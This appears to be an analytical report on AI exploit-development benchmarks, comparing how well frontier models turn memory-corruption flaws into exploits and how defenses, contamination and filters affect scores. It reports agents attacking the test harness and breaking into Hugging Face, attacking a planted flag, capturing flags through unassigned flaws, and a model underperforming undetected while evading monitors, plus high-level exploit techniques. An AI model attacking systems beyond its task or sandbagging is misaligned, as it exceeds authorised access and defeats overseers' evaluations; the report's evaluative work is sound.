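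### Whether hidden state explains the failures

The contest puzzles and ExploitBench show the steepest drop at a similar point. In both, the agent already has some control over memory and must then learn or reach an address outside the part it controls. If reasoning about runtime state is the hard part, models should struggle here. But in ExploitBench, this step also requires defeating a defense that V8's engineers built to stop an attacker who already has primitives inside the sandbox. The counts don't show whether a model failed because it couldn't find an address or because it knew the address but couldn't get past the defense.

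Results on the lower tiers contradict the strong form of the argument, that language models can't deal with runtime state at all. A model that passes the tier 3 checks has written an exploit that handles new objects at new positions in three different memory layouts. Five of the eight public models did this for at least one flaw. Mythos Preview went further and ran its own code, with the same tools and the same number of turns as the others. The results still allow a weaker claim, that models fail most often when they have to interpret a running program correctly over many steps.

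Jang and colleagues' kernel results fit this weaker claim. Their best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, received a description of each flaw and the patch. It crashed the kernel, or produced an equivalent error report, on 21 of 25 Linux tasks and built the requested primitive on 14. When it also received a proof of concept, it solved 23. That is a large gain, given that the agent could already cause a crash on most tasks. A good proof of concept also shows which objects the flaw affects and the order in which the kernel must allocate them, so it supplies some of the facts about memory that the source code leaves out. The agents did better where the path to the primitive produced visible evidence of progress, and worse where the heap layout, the timing of a race or a long setup hid it.

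On the Windows tasks, the same agent crashed the kernel in only 5 of 20 and solved one, so it mostly failed before it had any corrupted memory to reason about. Windows is closed source, but the Windows tasks also used different tools and required a different primitive. Jang and colleagues caution against attributing the result to any one of these differences.

Lacking the source code doesn't generally seem to decide whether a model succeeds. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents only two compiled versions of a program, one with the flaw and one with the patch, and no description of the change. The 100 tasks come from 53 open-source projects, and the main runs used programs without most of the standard defenses.

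| Agent's model | Triggered the flaw | Working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 |

Finding and triggering an unnamed flaw in compiled code is almost routine for two of these models, which are all newer than those in ExploitBench, but turning the flaw into an exploit is not. Some of the 100 flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the last column does not measure the models against what an expert could achieve. To allow for this, Wijayadi and colleagues looked at the 22 tasks that at least one agent had exploited. GPT-5.6 got no further than a crash on 2 of them, Opus 5 on 13 and Kimi K3 on 17. Choosing the tasks this way gives GPT-5.6 an advantage, because it had exploited 20 of the 22 itself. Still, GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 were nearly equal at triggering flaws, and GPT-5.6 was clearly better at turning them into exploits.

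The stage at which an agent stops can also change from one run to the next. On 20 of these tasks, GPT-5.6 produced an exploit in 12% of single attempts but exploited 25% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. Jang and colleagues repeated their Linux tests of GPT-5.4 five times, giving it a proof of concept. The model solved 8 to 13 of the 25 tasks each time, and 21 at least once. A single failed run is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the ability a stage requires.

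Wijayadi and colleagues also came close to testing runtime reasoning directly, by keeping the tools fixed and changing how much the model could reason. On the same 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 triggered 18 flaws and exploited 5 at its highest reasoning setting. With reasoning turned off, it triggered 6 and exploited none, although it could still run and debug the programs. Some of those failures came from clumsy use of the tools, however, and the runs with full reasoning cost about 13 times as much ($31 against $2), so they could also try more things.

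## ExploitGym and the effect of standard defenses

The contest puzzles and ExploitBench kept each target's defenses fixed, so we can't use them to measure how much a defense hinders an agent. ExploitGym is far larger, and Wang and colleagues built it so that agents can attack the same flaw with the usual defenses off or on. This comparison matters for the argument from runtime state because one of those defenses, ASLR, is designed to hide state. With ASLR off, an agent can look up addresses in its own copy of the program and write them straight into the exploit.

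### How the benchmark works

Of the 898 tasks, 520 concern ordinary C and C++ programs, 185 V8 and 193 the Linux kernel. The ordinary programs, which include the video converter FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL, come from projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs until one makes it misbehave. The V8 flaws come mainly from the Chromium project's issue tracker, where some reports came from fuzzers and others from people. The kernel flaws come from kernelCTF and from syzbot, a system that fuzzes Linux continuously. Developers had fixed every flaw before it entered the benchmark.

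The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw, a short description, the source code and the compiled program. For the kernelCTF flaws, people had already submitted complete exploits, so Wang and colleagues cut each one down to just the trigger. A second copy of the program runs elsewhere, alongside a newly generated flag. The agent can experiment freely on its own copy, but it has to attack the second one to get the flag.

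A flag proves code execution only if there is no easier way to read it. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the functions in V8's test shell that open files or run commands, and left out script interpreters that already let a script do either. They stored the kernel flag where only a true administrator of the machine can read it. Agents could download standard software packages and the tools for building V8 but could not search the web.

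Each model had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with the defenses off, in the scaffold its developer recommends. Anthropic ran the trials of its models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic write that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues mention an extra file of instructions for Mythos Preview, without reporting how much it helped.

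### Results with defenses off

The table gives each model's successes in May 2026, with the percentage of tasks of that kind in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 (21%) | 38 (21%) | 12 (6%) | 157 (17%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 (14%) | 27 (15%) | 22 (11%) | 120 (13%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 (7%) | 15 (8%) | 1 (1%) | 54 (6%) |
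| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 15 (2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 0 | 12 (1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 (1%) | 3 (2%) | 0 | 7 (1%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (1%) | 0 | 0 | 4 (under 1%) |

Mythos Preview solved ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6. Cheng and colleagues write that the strongest models of February 2026 could barely develop exploits, even with most defenses off. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* credits harder tests such as ExploitGym and ExploitBench with making gaps of this size visible.

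The three strongest models solved about the same share of tasks on V8 as on ordinary programs. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder, and the models did solve fewer V8 tasks, but there were nearly three times as many tasks on ordinary programs. The kernel was clearly harder for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4, and only a little harder for GPT-5.5.

On average, GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $35 and took 70 minutes, while its successful attempts cost $23 and took 50 minutes. Dividing the total cost of all attempts by the 120 successes gives about $260 per working exploit.

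One of GPT-5.4's successes used a flaw in V8's JIT compiler. The supplied input tripped an internal check only in a developer build. In the ordinary build, which the agent had to attack, it produced a harmless error message. The agent worked out how to turn the flaw into an out-of-bounds read, checked this with a debugger, then read arbitrary memory and took control of execution. This took 71 minutes, 447 shell commands and $15.80. With the defenses back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer exploit the flaw. In ExploitBench, no public model built a primitive from a JIT compiler flaw, although there the models also had to write the triggering input.

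Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws an attacker could exploit, so the percentages in the table don't show how close the models came to the best possible result. Fuzzers report whatever makes a program misbehave, and some of the flaws they find may not be exploitable. In V8, agents succeeded more often on flaws reported by people than on flaws found by fuzzers, which Wang and colleagues attribute to people reporting more serious bugs. Across all the experiments in the paper, agents exploited 239 different flaws. Mythos Preview solved about two-thirds of the exploitable flaws if there were only those 239, and about a sixth if all 898 were exploitable. The actual number is above 239, since a later model solved 293 of 869 tasks within six hours, according to *GLM-5.3*, a page from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

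### Longer runs and different models

The two-hour limit cut off Mythos Preview on 24% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%. The researchers also tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 with a six-hour limit. Opus 4.6 had nearly all its successes within 30 minutes, reaching 15 after two hours and 16 after six. Mythos Preview had 127 successes after two hours and 204 after six, and its total was still rising when time ran out.

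The 127 does not match the 157 in the main results because it comes from a separate run. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from a research group behind the benchmark, also gives both numbers without explaining the difference. A gap of 30 tasks is near the limit of what chance alone could produce. An agent given six hours may also use its time differently.

Whatever the cause, the gap between Mythos Preview's two runs makes the ranking of the top two models less certain. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 37 tasks in the main results, but by only 7 at the same point in its other run.

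Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved 91 of the same tasks. Mythos Preview alone solved another 66, and GPT-5.5 alone solved another 29. Wang and colleagues emphasize these differences and suggest that the models use qualitatively different strategies. But the overlap is still large. The shared tasks make up three-quarters of GPT-5.5's successes, and there would be only about 21 of them if the two models' successes were unrelated.

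Some of the divergence is probably also due to chance. In Jang and colleagues' repeated kernel tests, the same model solved different tasks from one run to the next. The same may be true in ExploitGym, where all the models together solved 190 tasks in the main experiment and the longer runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 added 49 more. Comparing two models properly would require several runs of each.

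### Flags captured through other flaws

The counts so far include only exploits of the flaw named in the task, but agents often captured the flag through a different one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are nearly level when all captured flags are counted. Mythos Preview captured 226, including 69 through a different flaw, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, including 90 through a different flaw.

Usually, the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the one it had been given, such as weaker input checks in adjacent code, and switched to that. Less often, it decided the given flaw was unexploitable and looked for another elsewhere in the program, by reading the source code or occasionally by fuzzing.

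Wang and colleagues have good reasons to leave these exploits out of the main score. Old versions of software contain many flaws, some easier to exploit than the intended one, and a model may already know about them. Limiting each task to one flaw also makes comparisons between models fairer. But when the question is whether models can write exploits at all, the extra flags count as successes, because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

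An AI judge distinguishes the two kinds of success, so the main results depend on its accuracy. The researchers used two judges, Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6. To test them, two of the researchers independently labeled a sample of successful runs and resolved their disagreements, which left 58 usable cases. The GPT-5.5 judge matched the human label in all 58, and the Claude judge matched it in 56. In the other two, the Claude judge wrongly accepted an exploit of an unrelated flaw.

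For most models, both judges scored every captured flag. They agreed on 294 of 313, and people decided the rest. Only the Claude judge scored the two models that Anthropic ran. In the sample, it misjudged two of 28 exploits of unrelated flaws, which suggests that Mythos Preview's true count is nearer 152 than 157. That estimate rests on only two errors, but it is enough to conclude that the judging doesn't explain the model's high score.

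### Turning the defenses on

The researchers then turned on standard defenses and reran each model on the tasks it had solved. For ordinary programs, the defenses were ASLR, stack canaries, and a compiler setting that lets ASLR move the program's own code as well as its libraries. For V8, they were ASLR and the V8 heap sandbox.

For the kernel, the defenses were its own version of ASLR and a restriction on user namespaces, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary user act as an administrator inside an isolated part of the system. The restriction keeps the attacker from reaching some kernel code, so an exploit that needs that code can fail even if the agent understands memory well.

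| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
| The other four | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0% |

The defenses stopped most of the exploits and widened the gaps between models. The four weakest models had 38 successes in total without the defenses, and none remained with them enabled. At GPT-5.5's rate, about seven would have remained.

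The researchers reran only the earlier successes with defenses on, so the table doesn't show that defenses cut Mythos Preview's ability by 71%, or that it can exploit only 45 of the 898 flaws with them on. A rerun can produce fewer successes even if nothing changes. For example, if an agent always solves 57 of the tasks with defenses off and solves another 200 half the time, its first run produces about 157 successes, including about 100 of the 200. If it then retries those 157 with defenses still off, it solves only about 107, because it fails about half of the 100 it had solved by luck.

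The agent also never retries the 100 tasks it failed by chance, some of which it might solve even with defenses on. So the drop from 157 to 45 probably overstates the effect of the defenses, and 45 probably understates how many flaws Mythos Preview could exploit despite them. My figures of 57 and 200 are invented, and the size of both errors is unknown. Rerunning the successful tasks with the defenses still off would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance.

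ExploitGym and ExploitBench give similar estimates of how much the V8 sandbox reduces each model's success, although they measure different things. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview kept 45% of its V8 exploits when the sandbox was turned on, and GPT-5.5 kept 11%. In ExploitBench, where the sandbox was always on, Mythos Preview got past it in 41% of the runs in which it had built a primitive inside, and GPT-5.5 got past it on 2 of 13 flaws, or 15%.

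The ExploitGym results for ordinary programs are harder to reconcile with the results on contest puzzles. Agents leaked an address nine times out of ten on contest programs that needed no heap exploitation. But Mythos Preview lost about three-quarters of its exploits against ordinary programs in ExploitGym with the defenses enabled.

Part of the explanation may be how the attacker communicates with the program. A contest puzzle is usually a network service that replies to messages, so an agent can make it reveal an address and then use that address in the next message. Many of ExploitGym's ordinary targets are small test programs that take a single input, so if one reveals an address, the attacker has no second message in which to use it. A script running in V8 can read an address and use it immediately, which may be why Mythos Preview kept a larger share of its V8 exploits. However, GPT-5.5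 did not show this pattern, and nobody has tested the explanation.

Some of the surviving exploits didn't need the hidden addresses. Wang and colleagues report that some agents changed only part of a pointer, or tried repeatedly until they guessed the few unknown bits that mattered. Others used published techniques to escape the V8 sandbox. On the kernel, some agents inferred hidden addresses from side effects of how the processor works. Berkeley RDI links these attacks to Meltdown, a processor flaw disclosed in 2018. In all these cases, the agent chose a plan that let it measure the victim's memory layout or work with less knowledge of it, rather than predicting the layout.

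### Why the kernel is harder

Wang and colleagues give four reasons why kernels are harder to exploit than other targets:

- All the processes on a machine share the kernel's heap, so other programs' activity disturbs the layout that the attacker is trying to arrange.
- Many kernel flaws are races whose timing the attacker can't fully control.
- A different version or configuration can change the kernel's behavior so much that the exploit needs a new strategy.
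- Debugging a kernel takes a special setup, and a crash leaves little information behind.

The first two involve hidden runtime state, so they fit the argument that runtime reasoning is the hard part. The third matters less for an agent that has a copy of the exact kernel it is attacking, as the agents in *Aftershock* did. The fourth limits what an agent can observe, but removing that limit doesn't solve the problem, since Pu and colleagues' agents often failed even with a working kernel debugger.

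Agents did fairly well on the contest kernel puzzles, succeeding in 7 of 12 attempts. The difference may come mostly from how the flaws were chosen. Contest writers make sure their puzzles can be solved, whereas a syzbot report only shows that Linux misbehaved, so some tasks based on these reports may be impossible. The contest sample is also small, with only six kernel puzzles.

Jang and colleagues' tests suggest that much of the difficulty comes after an agent has its first primitive, when it still has to gain control of the machine. Given a triggering input, Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold built the requested primitive for 23 of 25 Linux flaws. The same model and scaffold solved 1 of ExploitGym's 193 kernel tasks. The flaws were different, so the gap has more than one cause.

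GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the kernel, with 22 successes to 12 without the defenses and 8 to 3 with them, but it did worse on both other kinds of target. The counts are small, so some of its kernel lead could be luck. Still, the split result is some evidence against treating runtime reasoning as a single ability that a model has more or less of.

### Agents that gave up, refused or met a filter

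An agent can score zero on a task for reasons other than failing to reason about memory. I estimate that about half of Mythos Preview's runs and two-fifths of GPT-5.5's ended before the time limit without a flag. Some of those agents gave up, and others may have reached a spending limit.

Opus 4.7 is the clearest example of giving up. It solved 7 tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and spent much less. In the logs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often decided early that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped. The researchers gave most models their highest reasoning setting but chose a lower one for Opus 4.7 because of this habit. Some of the flaws may well be unexploitable, but other agents exploited at least 232 of those that Opus 4.7 did not. Its score therefore reflects poor judgment about when to stop as well as limited skill.

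Outright refusals had little effect on the results. All the OpenAI and Anthropic models ran under programs that turn off safety filters for approved security researchers. Those programs don't change what a model learned in training, and GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks on safety grounds. GLM-5.1 declined 23. If GPT-5.4 had attempted the tasks it declined and succeeded at its usual rate, it would have solved about two more.

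When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 solved nothing. In 88.2% of cases, the filters blocked the agent before it made any tool calls. In the rest, it averaged 4.4 requests to the model and was still exploring when it was blocked. An approved researcher could therefore get the performance behind GPT-5.5's score of 120, but someone who opens an ordinary account and asks for an exploit could not. The test used the standard prompt, which states the goal openly, so it doesn't measure how well the filters work against someone who disguises the request.

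Anthropic later took a similar approach with Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. When its filters flag a request as a possible cyberattack, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. According to the Mythos 5.1 system card, the filters fired consistently across every cyber evaluation Anthropic tested, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes bypassing the filters as extremely difficult but possible.

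Filters of this kind run on the company's servers, so they can't protect against a model that people download and run themselves. In Z.ai's own test, its downloadable GLM-5.3 solved 105 ExploitGym tasks within two hours, not far below GPT-5.5's score in May.

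## Whether benchmark scores measure skill or memory

In May 2026, the strongest model on ExploitBench managed to run its own code by exploiting 18 of the benchmark's 41 flaws. By September, GPT-6 Astra had done so with all 41. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports this score but warns that it may be inflated by contamination, which occurs when a model sees a test's flaws, or solutions to them, during training. People had exploited all 41 flaws before the benchmark existed, so a model may have read about those exploits. A model that remembers someone else's exploit has much less to work out about the program's memory, so a score based on recall is poor evidence about runtime reasoning.

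OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that announced the model, gives these scores. A dash means that it lists none.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 30.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | – | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | – | 22.0% |

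Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced successors to these models in November.

### A flaw recalled from memory

OpenAI illustrates the problem with one ExploitBench task. Astra received the description and patch for a 2023 V8 flaw but failed to build a working exploit from that flaw. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, from 2024, sketched an exploit technique based on it, and used that technique to run its own code. Under the benchmark's rules, Astra received full credit for the 2023 flaw.

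The switch was possible because a build of V8 old enough to contain one flaw also contains others discovered later. The exploit still had to pass the grader's randomized checks, so the run shows skill at exploitation. But Astra failed at the task it was given and instead exploited another flaw that it remembered.

ExploitBench's grader allows this because it checks what an exploit can do but doesn't trace how. For example, an exploit must return a random number to get credit for reading memory, but it can use any flaw that permits the read. Only the two lowest tiers are tied to the flaw in the task. They record whether the submission ran the patched code and whether it behaves differently on the fixed build. But a model whose exploit achieves code execution gets credit for all 16 abilities, so it doesn't have to pass the checks that would have shown it used a different flaw.

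One remedy is to run the finished exploit on the fixed build as well. If it still works, it didn't need the flaw that the patch removed. Failure is weaker evidence, because exploits often contain distances between pieces of compiled code, and a patch can change those distances. An exploit for a different flaw could therefore fail on the fixed build and appear to have used the patched one.

The grader for SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark about finding flaws in JavaScript engines, runs each proof of concept on the vulnerable version of the engine, a version with only the intended fix, and the latest version. OpenAI found that comparing these results did not reliably identify the cause, so it added an agent that reads the log of the attempt and checks whether repairing the relevant source files stops the proof of concept from working.

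ExploitGym's AI judge serves the same purpose, and in May it excluded more than two-fifths of the flags that GPT-5.5 captured. But the score then depends on how another model interprets a long log. The judges did well when Wang and colleagues compared them with human labels, but outsiders can repeat a random-number check far more easily than they can audit hundreds of verdicts. A judge also excludes exploits that would have worked for an attacker, so it makes sense to publish the counts before and after its exclusions, as Wang and colleagues did.

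### Comparing 100% with 39%

Because of the contamination, OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it. The two versions' scores measure different things, so the 61-point drop is not necessarily all due to memory.

On the original benchmark, OpenAI gave each model five attempts per flaw, counted how many of the 16 abilities it showed across those attempts, and averaged the result over all 41 flaws. Astra's 100% means it used every flaw to run its own code at least once in five attempts. Lower scores are harder to interpret, since GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% could come from 32 complete successes and almost none of the abilities on the other nine flaws, or from 25 complete successes and an average of 45% of the abilities on the other 16. Lee and Brumley's headline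 figures in May used the best of three attempts, so they are not directly comparable with these scores.

The newer version gives credit only for running code. Astra's 39.0% score on it must be an average over repeated trials, because the share of the 20 flaws that Astra exploited at least once would be a multiple of 5%.

Averaging alone could explain much of the gap. If Astra were scored on the best of five attempts, its score on the newer flaws would be between 39% and about 92%. It would stay at 39% if Astra always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others, because more attempts would add nothing. It would reach about 92% if every attempt at every flaw had an independent 39% chance of success (1 − 0.61⁵ ≈ 0.92).

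The newer tasks are probably harder, too. The original flaws come from a list of ones that people had exploited, whereas OpenAI warns that some of the 20 newer flaws may not allow code execution under the test's constraints. The newer version also includes official Chrome releases, while the original uses only V8, in older versions that don't all support the same defenses. These differences would lower a model's score even if it had memorized nothing.

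The 39% result is still the better evidence of skill. Astra can't have memorized exploits for flaws that became public after its training, so it had to work them out using whatever general techniques it had learned. Human experts also rely on published techniques. Astra found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits. Memory of past disclosures can't explain those discoveries, though it is unclear whether the runs that used them count toward the 39%.

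To measure how much memory contributes to scores, researchers would have to test one model under the same rules on similarly difficult flaws from just before and just after its training cutoff. OpenAI's two scores don't allow this comparison.

Remembered vulnerabilities can hardly explain Astra's lead over Sol on SRE-Bench, because the benchmark's 262 tasks come from 19 privately developed programs. Agents have to work out what the compiled programs do without the source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. However, the benchmark covers analysis rather than exploitation, and 262 tasks from 19 programs are weaker evidence than 262 unrelated tasks would be.

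### Limits on turns

OpenAI says Sol's 5.5% score on the newer flaws is an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit. At similar settings, Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is about three and a half times that figure, compared with seven times the 5.5%.

A larger turn budget roughly doubled Sol's score. Lee and Brumley had argued that more turns would not have helped the public models they tested in May, and they may have been right about those models. A turn limit favors models that need few steps, and Astra used far fewer output tokens than Sol. An attacker who pays by the token would value that efficiency, but a model that runs out of turns may not have reached the limit of its ability.

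Best-of-five scoring doesn't remove the effect of a turn limit. If an exploit takes a model 400 turns, five attempts of 300 turns will all fail unless one finds a shorter route. Extra attempts mainly make up for bad luck. Memory-corruption exploits often involve a long chain of stages, which a model is more likely to finish if each attempt can run longer.

### ExploitGym since May

Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym isn't directly comparable with the best score in May, 157 of 898 tasks (17%), because the test had changed. OpenAI's version has 869 tasks, of which 502 involve ordinary programs, 181 involve V8 and 186 involve the Linux kernel. Agents work offline and can't install packages. OpenAI also capped tokens instead of time.

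The missing tasks hardly matter, since removing all 29 would have raised Mythos Preview's score only from 17.5% to 18.1% even if every one had been impossible. The budget matters much more, as Mythos Preview's gains between two and six hours showed. A token cap also has no equivalent in hours that is fair to every model, because models generate tokens at different speeds and spend part of each run waiting for programs to compile or finish. The offline rule probably lowers scores somewhat, since an agent may lack a tool it could previously have downloaded.

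A result from June suggests how much the conditions can change a score. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported ExploitGym scores of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 specialized for security, and 25.95% for what was apparently the ordinary GPT-5.5. The second score equals 233 of 898 tasks, nearly twice the 120 that Wang and colleagues reported for GPT-5.5 in May. A single ranking of all these scores would also place GPT-5.5-Cyber well above the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and just below Astra.

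Comparisons within one company's tests are safer. OpenAI tested Astra and Sol under the same conditions, and with 869 tasks, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points, so Astra's 12-point lead is almost certainly real. The Claude scores are harder to compare with these because OpenAI lifted a six-hour time limit for its own two models, although it says they are fast enough that this made little difference. Mythos 5.1 and Sol differ by about one task, which is too little to tell which is better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 also reports that the model substantially outperforms Opus 5 on both ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

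OpenAI's launch table also gives each model's best score across reasoning settings. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results raises every score a little, and most for models tested at many settings. This is unlikely to explain a 12-point gap, but it is another reason to ignore differences of a point or two.

The highest possible score on ExploitGym is also well below 100%. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that they estimate 60 to 70% of the original 898 flaws allow code execution with the usual defenses off. If the same range applies to the 869 tasks as OpenAI ran them, Astra exploited between 61 and 71% of the exploitable flaws.

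Models that people can download and run themselves, such as GLM-5.3, are some way behind the best ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the gap on its cyber tests was smaller than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, but cautioned that this doesn't predict whether these models will match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Saturated tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. In the spring of 2026, saturation hid a real difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The two models scored about the same on a range of security tests, so some people argued that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities.

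Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was between 2 and 3 months ahead. These estimates are rough, with ranges of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from a few benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

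Epoch AI found two explanations for the earlier impression that Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and on many of the tests, models were already close to the highest achievable scores. One such test is CyberGym, which requires a model only to trigger a known flaw. About 5% of its flaws have descriptions too vague to identify them, so even an excellent model can't be expected to reach 100%. According to Neowin, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5. Part of this difference arises because the two tests require different skills, but people who looked only at CyberGym, the easier test, would have missed the larger gap.

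By September, ExploitBench was saturated as well. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried, so the benchmark can't distinguish Astra from a stronger model or show whether more reasoning helps it. OpenAI also retired two of its older security tests because models had saturated them.

Testers are starting to use targets with no planted flaws and no prepared solution, so models can rely less on memory. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers real software and hardware, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a simulated company network. Such tests can still involve known flaws, and they measure more than memory corruption, so they supplement the exploit benchmarks but don't replace them.

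### Refusals and safeguards

Like the ExploitGym results from May, OpenAI's newer scores come from models with fewer safeguards than ordinary users get. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says its results reflect Astra with access under Daybreak Blue, a program for defensive security work, rather than the default version. The version OpenAI launched refuses even to create proof-of-concept exploits.

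OpenAI's table of scores lists the two Mythos results on ExploitGym under the names Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, and OpenAI attributes them to Mythos only in a footnote. A reader could easily mistake 30.4% for the public model's score.

Safeguards may also have lowered Opus 5's score on SRE-Bench. It scored 12.5%, far below Sol's 55.9%, although the two were much closer on both exploit benchmarks. The gap could come from blocked requests or from Opus 5 being worse at analyzing compiled programs.

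A model could also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model managed to underperform on tests without being caught. That result came from adversarial testing, so it isn't evidence that Astra held back on the exploit benchmarks, and its high scores make that unlikely. But the result makes low scores from future models harder to trust.

### Agents that attack the test

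An agent can also get a flag by attacking the test instead of the target. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

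The benchmark creates part of the incentive to bypass the assigned flaw. If 30 to 40% of the assigned flaws don't permit code execution, an agent that keeps trying to exploit one of them can capture the flag only by using another flaw or by attacking the system around the test.

After the incident, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag in the surrounding software. A well-behaved agent should leave this flag alone. Extracting it took about as much effort as solving one of the benchmark's easier tasks. Sol, run at its highest reasoning setting and without production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI's launch page gives 48.2% for Sol's attacks.

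OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target this test, though it penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions in training in general. It also cautions that the test covers only two planted services, so the absence of attacks is limited evidence of how Astra would behave elsewhere.

A captured flag in ExploitGym is weak evidence of skill until someone has checked where it came from. The offline rule in the newer version makes such attacks harder, and the judge should reject any flag that an agent took from outside the target. When the judging is sound, these attacks can also lower a model's score, because an agent that uses tokens on the surrounding system has fewer left for the task.

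## Supervised tests on real software

AI developers now also test their models on browsers, kernels and other software in everyday use, and often leave the model to find the flaw itself. They do this partly because a model can't have memorized an exploit for a flaw that nobody has reported. People supervise the runs or check the exploits afterwards. These tests are closer to real attacks than benchmarks are, but several of them leave out some of the target's defenses.

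### The Firefox 147 test

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found several vulnerabilities in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed them in version 148. When Anthropic asked the model to exploit these flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic then made the exercise a repeatable test. The agent receives the crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered, sorted into 50 categories. It also receives a program that runs Firefox's JavaScript engine much as the browser does when it handles a web page, but without the browser's process sandbox and other defenses. To succeed, the agent has to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which requires code execution beyond what JavaScript allows. An attempt earns half marks if it only crashes the program with values the attacker chose in the processor's registers. The agent makes five attempts starting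 from each category, or 250 in all.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit 181 times and got control of the registers another 29 times. The 181 exploits are 72.4% of 250 attempts, the same percentage given in *Firefox 147*, a web page that summarizes the charts in Anthropic's system card. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

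| Model | Controlled the registers or better | Working exploit | Share of the former that became exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 210 | 181 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 218 | 131 | 60% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 225 | 221 | 98% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 245 | – |
| Mythos Preview, two flaws removed | 213 | 11 | 5% |

Almost every success by Mythos Preview relied on the same two flaws, whichever category the agent started from. When Anthropic removed the crashes caused by those flaws, the model got partial control as often as before but almost never finished an exploit. The gap between 181 successes and 2 therefore mostly reflects how reliably each model can exploit those two flaws. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited one.

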